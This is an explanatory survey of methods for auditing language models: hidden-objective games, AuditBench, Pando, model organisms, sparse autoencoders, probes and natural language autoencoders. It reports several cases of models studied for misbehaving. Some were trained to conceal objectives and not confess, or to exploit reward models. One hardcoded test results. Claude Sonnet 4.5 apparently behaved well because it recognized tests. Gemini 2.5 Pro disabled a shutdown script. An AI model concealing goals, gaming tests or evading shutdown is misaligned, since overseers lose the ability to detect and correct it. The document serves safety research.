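Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a well-known game in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a model's answers during training, by exploiting flaws in how they score. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws, and it began to exploit others that it had encountered only in the documents. Further training taught it to conceal the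 objective.

Three of the four blinded teams found the hidden objective. All three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included SAEs, prompt-based attacks and searches of the data. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and failed. The game shows that people with good access can find a hidden objective, but not how much interpretability helped, since the successful teams could also read the documents used to train the objective into the model. One model and four teams are also too few to estimate a detection rate.

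Human teams cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead and built 56 models for it to audit. They trained each model, starting from Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or opposing AI regulation. They planted each behavior in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it or with documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method rewards evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalizes confessions.

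The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and an audit counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each model and tool:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
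| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the model produce unusual text rather than looking inside it, and a second model writes many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these tools did no better than ordinary chat.

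Whether tools that use activations helped depended on how the model was trained. On models trained with documents and the milder training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with demonstrations instead of documents, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. On models given the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. On the hardest group of models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

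Individual cases can look much better than these averages. In one model that opposed AI regulation, SAE features about AI governance led the agent to ask about policy, and it found the behavior in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 by chatting alone. It found the behavior in 14 audits with activation oracles, which are verbalizers that answer questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. Reporting only the SAE result would have been accurate but misleading about which tool to choose.

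A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For a model that cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, the SAE found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent still asked only general coding questions. Steering toward honesty was harmful because steered models often output false confessions, which the agent then pursued. Success rates therefore depend on both the tool and the agent, and a better agent might change the ranking of tools.

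These detection rates also come without matching false-alarm rates. All 56 models have a planted behavior, and the agent's nine wrong guesses are not penalized. The agent also knows there is a behavior to find, while an auditor of a real model does not know whether it has a hidden behavior.

The number of behaviors limits the conclusions too, because repeating an audit 16 times does not add new behaviors. Suppose a tool found all 14. If it missed 19% of behaviors of this kind in general, it would still have about a 5% chance of such a perfect record, since 0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05. Even this calculation applies only to behaviors chosen and planted in the same way. (How a detection rate should affect a decision is a separate question.)

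### When the model explains itself

An interpretability tool may appear to help when an auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to rule this out. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy follows its own decision tree, which uses one to four of the facts. Some copies learned to explain their real rule, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation.

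An agent saw ten decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly, with margins of error of about two points:

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
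| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Search over decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model to explain itself worked best when its explanations were truthful. Otherwise, relevance patching, a refined gradient method, led by three to five points. SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

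The last row shows the results of a program that takes a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the ten decisions, without looking inside the model. When the explanations were false, it did as well as relevance patching, which makes even the successful result look modest. The program did have an advantage, because it was restricted to decision trees, and an auditor would not normally know that the rule was one.

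Relevance patching was much better at identifying the facts that mattered. Without explanations, its F1 score on this task, which penalizes both omissions and false inclusions, was 78.4, compared with 61.6 for the ten decisions alone. Much of this advantage disappeared because the agent also had to find the exact thresholds, such as a risk above 70.

Zhong and colleagues also examined what the tools' scores depended on. Whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores. For the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into predictions of the next token, being part of the rule accounted for about 2% of the variation, while the identity of the fact accounted for 47%. Logit lens scores mostly reflected the prompt's mention of a car's color or price, rather than whether the model used it.

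Zhong and colleagues argue that a method that struggles on such simple models is unlikely to succeed in a harder audit. This reasoning holds only if planting the rule did not itself make the model harder to interpret.

### Planted behaviors can be too easy or too hard to find

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested that assumption on 80 of the *Pando* models and found considerable side damage. The models' general chat quality was 85.7% of the original model's, and a judge could often tell their worked solutions to mathematics problems from the original's. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with preference training, which teaches a model to favor one answer over another, much of the damage disappeared. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is a correlation, but it suggests that damage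 to the test models caused some of the tool's failures.

Other evidence suggests that planted behaviors are too easy to find. Researchers usually create model organisms through narrow fine-tuning, training a finished model on data about little except the planted behavior. Julian Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that this training leaves traces even when the model reads unrelated text. Averaging the difference between the activations of the trained model and the original, then amplifying it, was often enough to reveal the behavior. Adding unrelated data to the training made their methods less successful.

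Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much interpretability results depend on the training method in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained two small models to have three harmless quirks, including false beliefs about baking cakes and a preference for Italian food. Within each family, they adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed the quirk about equally often. Activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and its variant, the Jacobian lens, still gave very different results for different versions. No training method consistently produced the easiest models to interpret across quirks, tools and models.

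Two of the methods often made quirks harder to find. One inserted the quirk during the model's original preference training, alongside everything else the model was learning, which is probably closer to how an unwanted behavior would arise by accident. The other trained a fresh model on the answers of one that already had the quirk, and the resulting models were generally far less readable. Tools may therefore work less well on real models than on ordinary model organisms, but Szablewski and colleagues' more realistic versions are still small models with planted quirks.

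More realistic training does not always have the same effect on how easily a planted bias can be detected. Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' gender, age and race in a model that answers medical questions, and audited 163 versions. The Jacobian lens picked up more of the race bias in versions that had kept more medical knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in versions that had kept better chat quality (−0.40). Benchmark designers therefore cannot assume that their models are easier to audit than real ones, or harder, and correct for the difference.

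Wang and colleagues propose checking each model organism for general ability and natural output before using it, and moving its weights part of the way back to the original model:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where W₀ are the original weights, W₁ the weights after training and q a number between 0 and 1. In one model with the age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 did not reduce how often it gave biased answers, but at 0.6 and below the bias became too weak. They also advise against routinely mixing in general chat data, the remedy for activation traces, because it changed the style of the models' reasoning. In one comparison, bulleted lists appeared in 11.1% of the reasoning, up from 1.5% in the original. As they concede, these checks are only proxies for realism. A model can resemble the original on every measure and still store the planted behavior in an unnatural way.

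How much such damage matters depends on the purpose. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and coherent preferences on released model organisms, including those from AuditBench. One commenter replied that the models were still as good assistants as before, but worried that their quirks were too conspicuous for a demanding test of auditing.

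### Behaviors nobody planted

Researchers can study odd behaviors that a model already has instead of planting new ones. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search for such behaviors in responses to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from Gemma-3-27B misstated which numbers a short piece of code could return. The agent traced the error to the code's parameter names, "max" and "min". When it renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers contained the error.

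These experiments provide the correct answers for a prediction test. A second agent sees the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates whether the edit would change the behavior. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective if it changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15. They gave the agent activation oracles, SAEs or a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which pairs a verbalizer with a second model that must rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's description. All three had succeeded in earlier auditing games. None of them improved the predictions on either model tested, and replacing the agent with models from two other companies did not change this.

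Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is that planted secrets stand out. For example, a model that hides a secret word may represent that word in its activations when nothing in the prompt mentions it, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. In the code example, the parameter names that caused the error were visible in the prompt. The agent needed to learn that they caused it, but the tools almost never described such a connection. The NLA's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

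However, the comparison changes both the behaviors, which are natural instead of planted, and the task, which is to predict the effect of an edit rather than to discover a secret. A tool that is good at noticing unexpected concepts could fail this test and still be useful in an audit. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded steering and patching because changing the model's activations would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict.

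Model organisms remain the only way to test whether an auditor can find a secret that a model conceals and that is known to exist. Google DeepMind's interpretability team values auditing games because they test whether researchers have understood something true about a model. But the team considers constructed model organisms so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that do not generalize, and it expects projects to justify using them.

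## Comparing a method with simpler ones on real tasks

Researchers can test a new method on a task with a measurable result, such as recognizing harmful requests, and compare it with simpler methods, such as a written instruction, a linear probe or a reader who sees only the transcript. They don't need to know the correct description of the model's internals to do this. In *AuditBench* and *Pando*, tools that read a model's activations often did no better than prompting the model or studying its past decisions. A method that does worse than simpler ones may still describe the model correctly, but people who want the task done have no reason to use it.

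Outperforming simpler methods is little evidence of a method's value if the researchers chose weak baselines or tuned them carelessly. It also does not show that the method's explanation is true, since a feature can be a good detector even if researchers have mislabeled it.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-studied example, and they show why such comparisons matter. Researchers have mostly judged them by internal scores that involve no practical task.

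### Reconstruction and sparsity

An SAE converts an activation x into a list h of entry strengths, most of them zero, and uses the dictionary directions to rebuild an approximation x̂. In the basic design, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe it, training minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes entries for being active, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers usually report the average number of active entries, called L0, along with a measure of how well the model still predicts text when they replace its activations with the rebuilt ones:

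loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀).

H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss with the rebuilt activations, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the SAE recovers (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2.0), or 95%, of the loss. A design counts as an improvement if it recovers more at the same L0.

Reconstruction accuracy and the number of active entries don't depend on whether the entries mean anything. An infinitely large dictionary could store every possible activation as its own entry. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active entry, but it would explain nothing about them.

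Sparsity can also distort the entries. Every pig is a mammal, so a straightforward dictionary would activate two entries for a pig, "pig" and "mammal". An SAE can activate only one by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead. Researchers call this feature absorption. Anyone who used the second entry to detect mammals would miss the pigs.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, learns general and specific entries together. It ranked fifth on loss recovered when few entries were active, but in the usual range of L0 it did best on five of the eight measures, including the measure for absorption. Larger dictionaries generally improved loss recovered and automatic interpretability scores, but they worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE. Someone choosing an SAE by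 reconstruction would therefore have picked the wrong design for several uses.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that the benchmark's own measures can also be unreliable. One measure takes a classifier that relies on both profession and gender, and tests whether ablating a few SAE entries removes its reliance on gender. When Chanin ablated 500 entries, the score fell as the SAE trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. The Matryoshka design's good results on this measure are therefore weak evidence in its favor, although it also did well on other measures.

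Chanin then compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, training each from three random starting points. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the four versions more reliably than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. The precision of reconstruction scores may help explain why researchers kept using them despite their weak connection to practical use.

### Steering and detecting concepts

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with each other. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with other methods on detecting a concept in text and steering a model to include it in its answers. It tested two Gemma-2 models at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer taken from existing labels of SAE entries. Each concept had 144 training examples. Half contained the concept and were written by another language model, and half were ordinary answers from the model being tested. The test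 examples included difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense.

For steering, the models answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed them toward a concept. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the user's question therefore scores nothing.

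| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

SAEs seem to have done badly at detection mainly because the automatic labels pointed to the wrong entries. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose an entry, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But an SAE used this way needs the same labeled data as a probe, and it barely beat counting words. This also suggests that many concepts could be detected from the vocabulary of the artificial texts, so the detection test was probably fairly easy.

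Choosing better entries did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, which also suggests that detecting a property and controlling it are different abilities. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while SAE steering stayed at about 0.17.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly defend SAEs. Instead of using the automatic labels, they matched entries with the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and tuned the steering strength separately for each entry. On several sites, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but below prompting.

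This suggests that bad labels were part of the problem. However, the LoRA score came from the original concepts, and the new ones were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Keeping only the best matches also favors SAEs, because a user who wants to steer toward a particular concept may find no good entry for it. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is a hard baseline to beat, since developers train these models to follow instructions. They think SAE steering is more useful for checking what an entry represents than for controlling a model in practice.

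### Probing with SAE features

SAE features might help most when a probe has poor training data. If an SAE has already separated the meaningful concepts, a probe could choose a few of them and be less likely to learn noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. The SAE probes selected the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a weighted sum of them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations.

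With enough methods to choose from, one will often do well on a given test by luck. The team therefore compared two hypothetical practitioners who each select a method on validation data and then use it on separate test data. The first could choose only among the baselines, while the second could also choose SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, the second practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than the first.

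SAE probes did not help on average in harder conditions either. The team cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped up to half the labels. They also tested probes on data that differed from the training data. In one such task, a probe had to recognize the phrase "living room". One SAE entry had an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all, so it detected the English words rather than the concept.

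A stronger baseline removed much of one apparent success for SAEs. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each entry's highest value across the prompt instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied this approach, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the team added a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

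Newer SAE designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a safety task in 2025. Their probes had to recognize when a user of Gemma 2 9B intended harm, even if the prompt included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past the model's refusals. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for words in a dangerous instruction.

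An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE entry fit even the training data well. Probes using about 20 entries fit the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did noticeably worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAE probes therefore did worse than the linear probe, though its near-perfect score meant they could at best have tied with it.

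Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored about 0.002 lower in AUROC than probes on the original activations when prompts were similar to the training data, but 0.048 lower on the new prompts. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts, which an average reconstruction score would not reveal.

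The team could not tell whether this was a flaw in their SAE or in SAEs generally. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have failed to learn the right ones. The SAE's dictionary may also represent misleading patterns as clearly as useful ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few entries would not keep it from learning the wrong pattern.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

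All of these tasks specify the concept in advance, which suits supervised methods such as probes. An SAE doesn't need this, so it may be more useful for discovery. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful set contained only instructions. They corrected this and other format differences before the comparison. Those corrections probably improved the linear probe's results too, so the final scores understate how much the SAE contributed.

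Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes, using SAE entries to find problems in two datasets. In a dataset of AI-written and human-written text, an entry for periods and other punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended in a period, while the human texts more often ended in a space. In a well-known grammar dataset, an entry for ungrammatical text kept responding to sentences labeled as grammatical, many of which turned out to be ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels.

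The team then used ordinary linear probes to find both problems too. For the first, they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that punctuation scored highest. The SAE's grammar entry was still considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe on the mislabeled sentences, and having thousands of entries with searchable descriptions is convenient. But because simpler tools can also find the problems, the original discoveries are weaker evidence that SAEs are needed.

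A few other results are positive. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which, when labeled data was scarce, ablating SAE features worked better than baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text). Smith and colleagues consider this a niche setting because the concept is simple enough for an SAE to capture easily. They still expect SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behavior, and found them potentially useful in audits.

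Claims that a method has discovered something also need a baseline. In their 2026 study of edited prompts, Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Claude Opus could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behavior alone. Karvonen and colleagues already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Still, a special tool adds little if a language model can suggest the same hypothesis without it.

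### Proxy tasks and simple methods first

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team concluded that it had learned more from tests such as harmful-intent detection than from improving SAE reconstruction. The team had spent much of 2024 reducing the error with which SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, but it could not say what a lower error meant or how low the error needed to be. Tests such as harmful-intent detection also contributed to its decision to give SAEs lower priority.

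The team now recommends that researchers choose a long-term goal and then a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that stands in for that goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had made progress toward the goal. The task can also test understanding. For example, a researcher who thinks they have found a mechanism can predict what an intervention will do, then check.

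In one of the team's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's established tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. SAE features did not work better than this simple direction. The direction itself might have contained something that caused the misbehavior. The team thinks this is unlikely but worth checking in such cases.

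The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish a set of math problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the math problems, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

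### Objections to proxy tasks

The DeepMind team acknowledges that a proxy task can stop tracking the goal when researchers optimize for it. A lie detector that looks for explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge, and to replace the task when they do.

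In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that the reward for reconstructing the activation kept improving over 500 steps of NLA training, while some measures of the descriptions' usefulness did not. Scores on their usefulness tests rose sharply in the first 100 steps, but two later declined. One tested whether the descriptions of a model's activations revealed how it had solved a math problem, and the other whether they revealed when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace such information with details that help reconstruction more. In the extreme case, an NLA could reconstruct the activation well by repeating the text that produced it. Because progress on one test did not guarantee progress on another, they recommend using many.

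Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the DeepMind proposal for a different reason. He argued that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that asking how research will be useful leads people away from them. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before developing them. Ngo also worried that much of AI safety research no longer aims at a fundamental understanding of intelligence, though he later clarified that this broader complaint was not mainly about the DeepMind team.

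The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it the field should do. They expect researchers to do too much of it by default, because many researchers enjoy it most. They still recommend exploratory projects, but for a fixed period, often about two weeks, after which the researchers decide whether to continue and look for a task that confirms what they have found. The team regards this as a check, not necessarily a deadline for results. Others in the discussion defended incremental work more strongly, arguing that most progress happens this way and that it can greatly reduce the risks from AI without a complete theory of intelligence.

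The SAE results support the team's argument for practical tests, but they do not show how much open-ended research to fund. Avoiding practical tasks did not keep SAE researchers from optimizing a proxy, since they were already optimizing reconstruction. However, a two-week check could end a project whose benefits take years to appear, and nobody would know what it would have discovered.

### Comparing tools with the transcript alone

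The simplest baseline for a tool meant to explain a model's behavior is a reader who sees only the conversation, and the strength of this baseline depends on the reader. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, an essayist's native language and the period of a book. Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. The NLA revealed knowledge that Qwen had failed to report, but an auditor with a stronger model would have needed the NLA less.

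Karvonen and colleagues used this baseline in their test of edited prompts and found that activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs gave no improvement over the transcript alone. In their main test, Opus 4.8 made the predictions, with up to five tool calls each. The edits that made no difference were hard to dismiss because they came from hypotheses that the agent investigating the behavior had thought worth testing.

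The researchers tried to make the tools more useful by revising the instructions by hand and by having Claude Fable 5 optimize prompts and settings overnight, but neither helped. The agents did use the tools, but the gains and losses canceled out. The tool output sometimes led an agent to the right answer, for example by revealing that the model had memorized something, and at other times was misleading or missed what mattered.

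The team also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behavior. The trained models improved considerably, but were not clearly better than Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. In a further test, the team trained two small models on the same data about one of them. The other model predicted that model's behavior as well as the model itself did, which gave no sign that the models used private knowledge of their internal states.

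This prediction task has no practical use in itself, because anyone with access to the model can simply run the edited prompt. Karvonen and colleagues defend it as a proxy for questions that no simple experiment can answer, such as whether a model's unstated awareness of being tested affected its behavior. They consider failure on the checkable questions a bad sign for the harder ones. That evidence is weaker the more the two kinds of question differ, and they may differ because an auditor may be looking for a thought that appears nowhere in the transcript.

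## Checking explanations written in plain language

A description in English is easier to use than a probe score or a list of SAE entries, but harder to check. One paragraph can make a dozen claims, and fluent writing makes the false ones sound as convincing as the true ones. The usual test is whether a second model, given only the description, can recover the numbers it describes. Researchers first used this test on labels for single neurons and later built it into the training of natural language autoencoders (NLAs).

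### Labels for neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. A neuron here is one of the numbers that an MLP computes. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation at each token and writes a short label, such as "words that express regret".
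2. A model that sees only the label and a passage predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real ones a:

ρ = cov(s, a) / (σₛ σₐ).

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activity, and about 0 if the label doesn't help predict it. The OpenAI team reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4's labels were worse than people's. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and used them to revise its labels.

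A high score does not show that a label is right, because the label may name something that tends to occur with whatever activates the neuron in some texts but not in others. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They chose neurons in BERT's last layer and read the sentences that activated each one most. In one dataset, the top sentences for neuron 221 included questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in other datasets suggested at least two other interpretations. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

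One possible cause is that each dataset occupies only part of the activation space, so its top sentences may share a pattern that does not hold elsewhere. The neurons may still be meaningful, since according to the survey, BERT also has some directions whose meaning holds more widely. But a label based on one kind of text needs testing on other kinds.

Jing Huang and colleagues applied two stricter tests to the GPT-4 labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). The first checks whether the neuron is active on all texts that refer to the labeled concept and on no others. The second intervenes on the neuron to check whether the model uses it to represent the concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and their neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model represented the concept.

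### Activation oracles

Activation verbalizers describe one or a few activations from a single text, whereas a label summarizes how a neuron behaves across many texts. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers to answer any question about an activation. Each of these oracles is a language model that receives the activation as part of its input, followed by a question in English. It learned from LatentQA's question-and-answer examples, yes-or-no classification tasks, and the task of predicting the text before or after the activation. Adding more kinds of training data consistently improved the results.

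In one demonstration, the team examined a model that had learned to play Taboo, a game in which it hints at a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified both the model's goal and the secret word, "tree".

But the question can also lead the oracle to invent an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained oracles of their own and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted their scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an unrelated story about memorable brand names. (The team used a single narrow dataset, which probably made this worse.)

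### Natural language autoencoders

An NLA does not need a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, train it as follows:

1. They take an activation h from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the model, receives h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
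3. The reconstructor, another copy that ends at the layer h came from, reads only z and outputs an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. The verbalizer's reward is based on −‖h − ĥ‖². Reinforcement learning makes descriptions that lead to a closer estimate more likely, while the reconstructor learns to produce better estimates from the descriptions.

This reward does not require readable English. When the team started with plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read the text leading up to each activation and described what a model might be "thinking" at that point. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer's wording close to the style it had learned from this training.

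The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is the average over many activations and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The summaries alone typically gave 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The team also tested whether the descriptions became more informative, using five tasks where they knew what information the activation should contain. Scores improved with training for all three models, although some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on one classification task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks.

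Another experiment tested whether a description captures something that affects the model's output. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended the next line with "mouse" or "house".

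The descriptions also contain many false claims, and their rate stayed roughly the same throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims were more reliable if they recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. The team therefore recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming important findings by other means.

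### Why a good reconstruction does not make a description true

In *Natural language autoencoders*, its public announcement of the method, Anthropic calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. But the reward depends on the explanation only through the estimate ĥ, so a true explanation and a false one earn the same reward if they lead to the same estimate.

A description can identify an activation correctly and still be wrong about what it does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a description in two parts. The first part is that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be all the reconstructor needs to find the activation. Someone could then replace the second part with a claim that the model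 is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as much as the new words changed the reconstructor's estimate of the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time to test how much the reconstructor depends on true ones. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text damaged it more than deleting unrelated ones, though both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld take this as evidence that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the topic, not to whether it is true. However, a related false claim is often partly true. A description that names the wrong Korean chronicle still conveys that the text is about Korean history, and the reconstructor may be responding to that part. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the test did not cover claims about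 purpose or belief.

To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to describe 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, and counted a response as aware if any description mentioned a test. This method flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The share of responses flagged was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. The share fell or stayed the same when the team made the prompts more realistic, and changed as expected when they steered the model toward or away from awareness. But in one test where the model sometimes remarked on being tested, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness than the model's remarks did.

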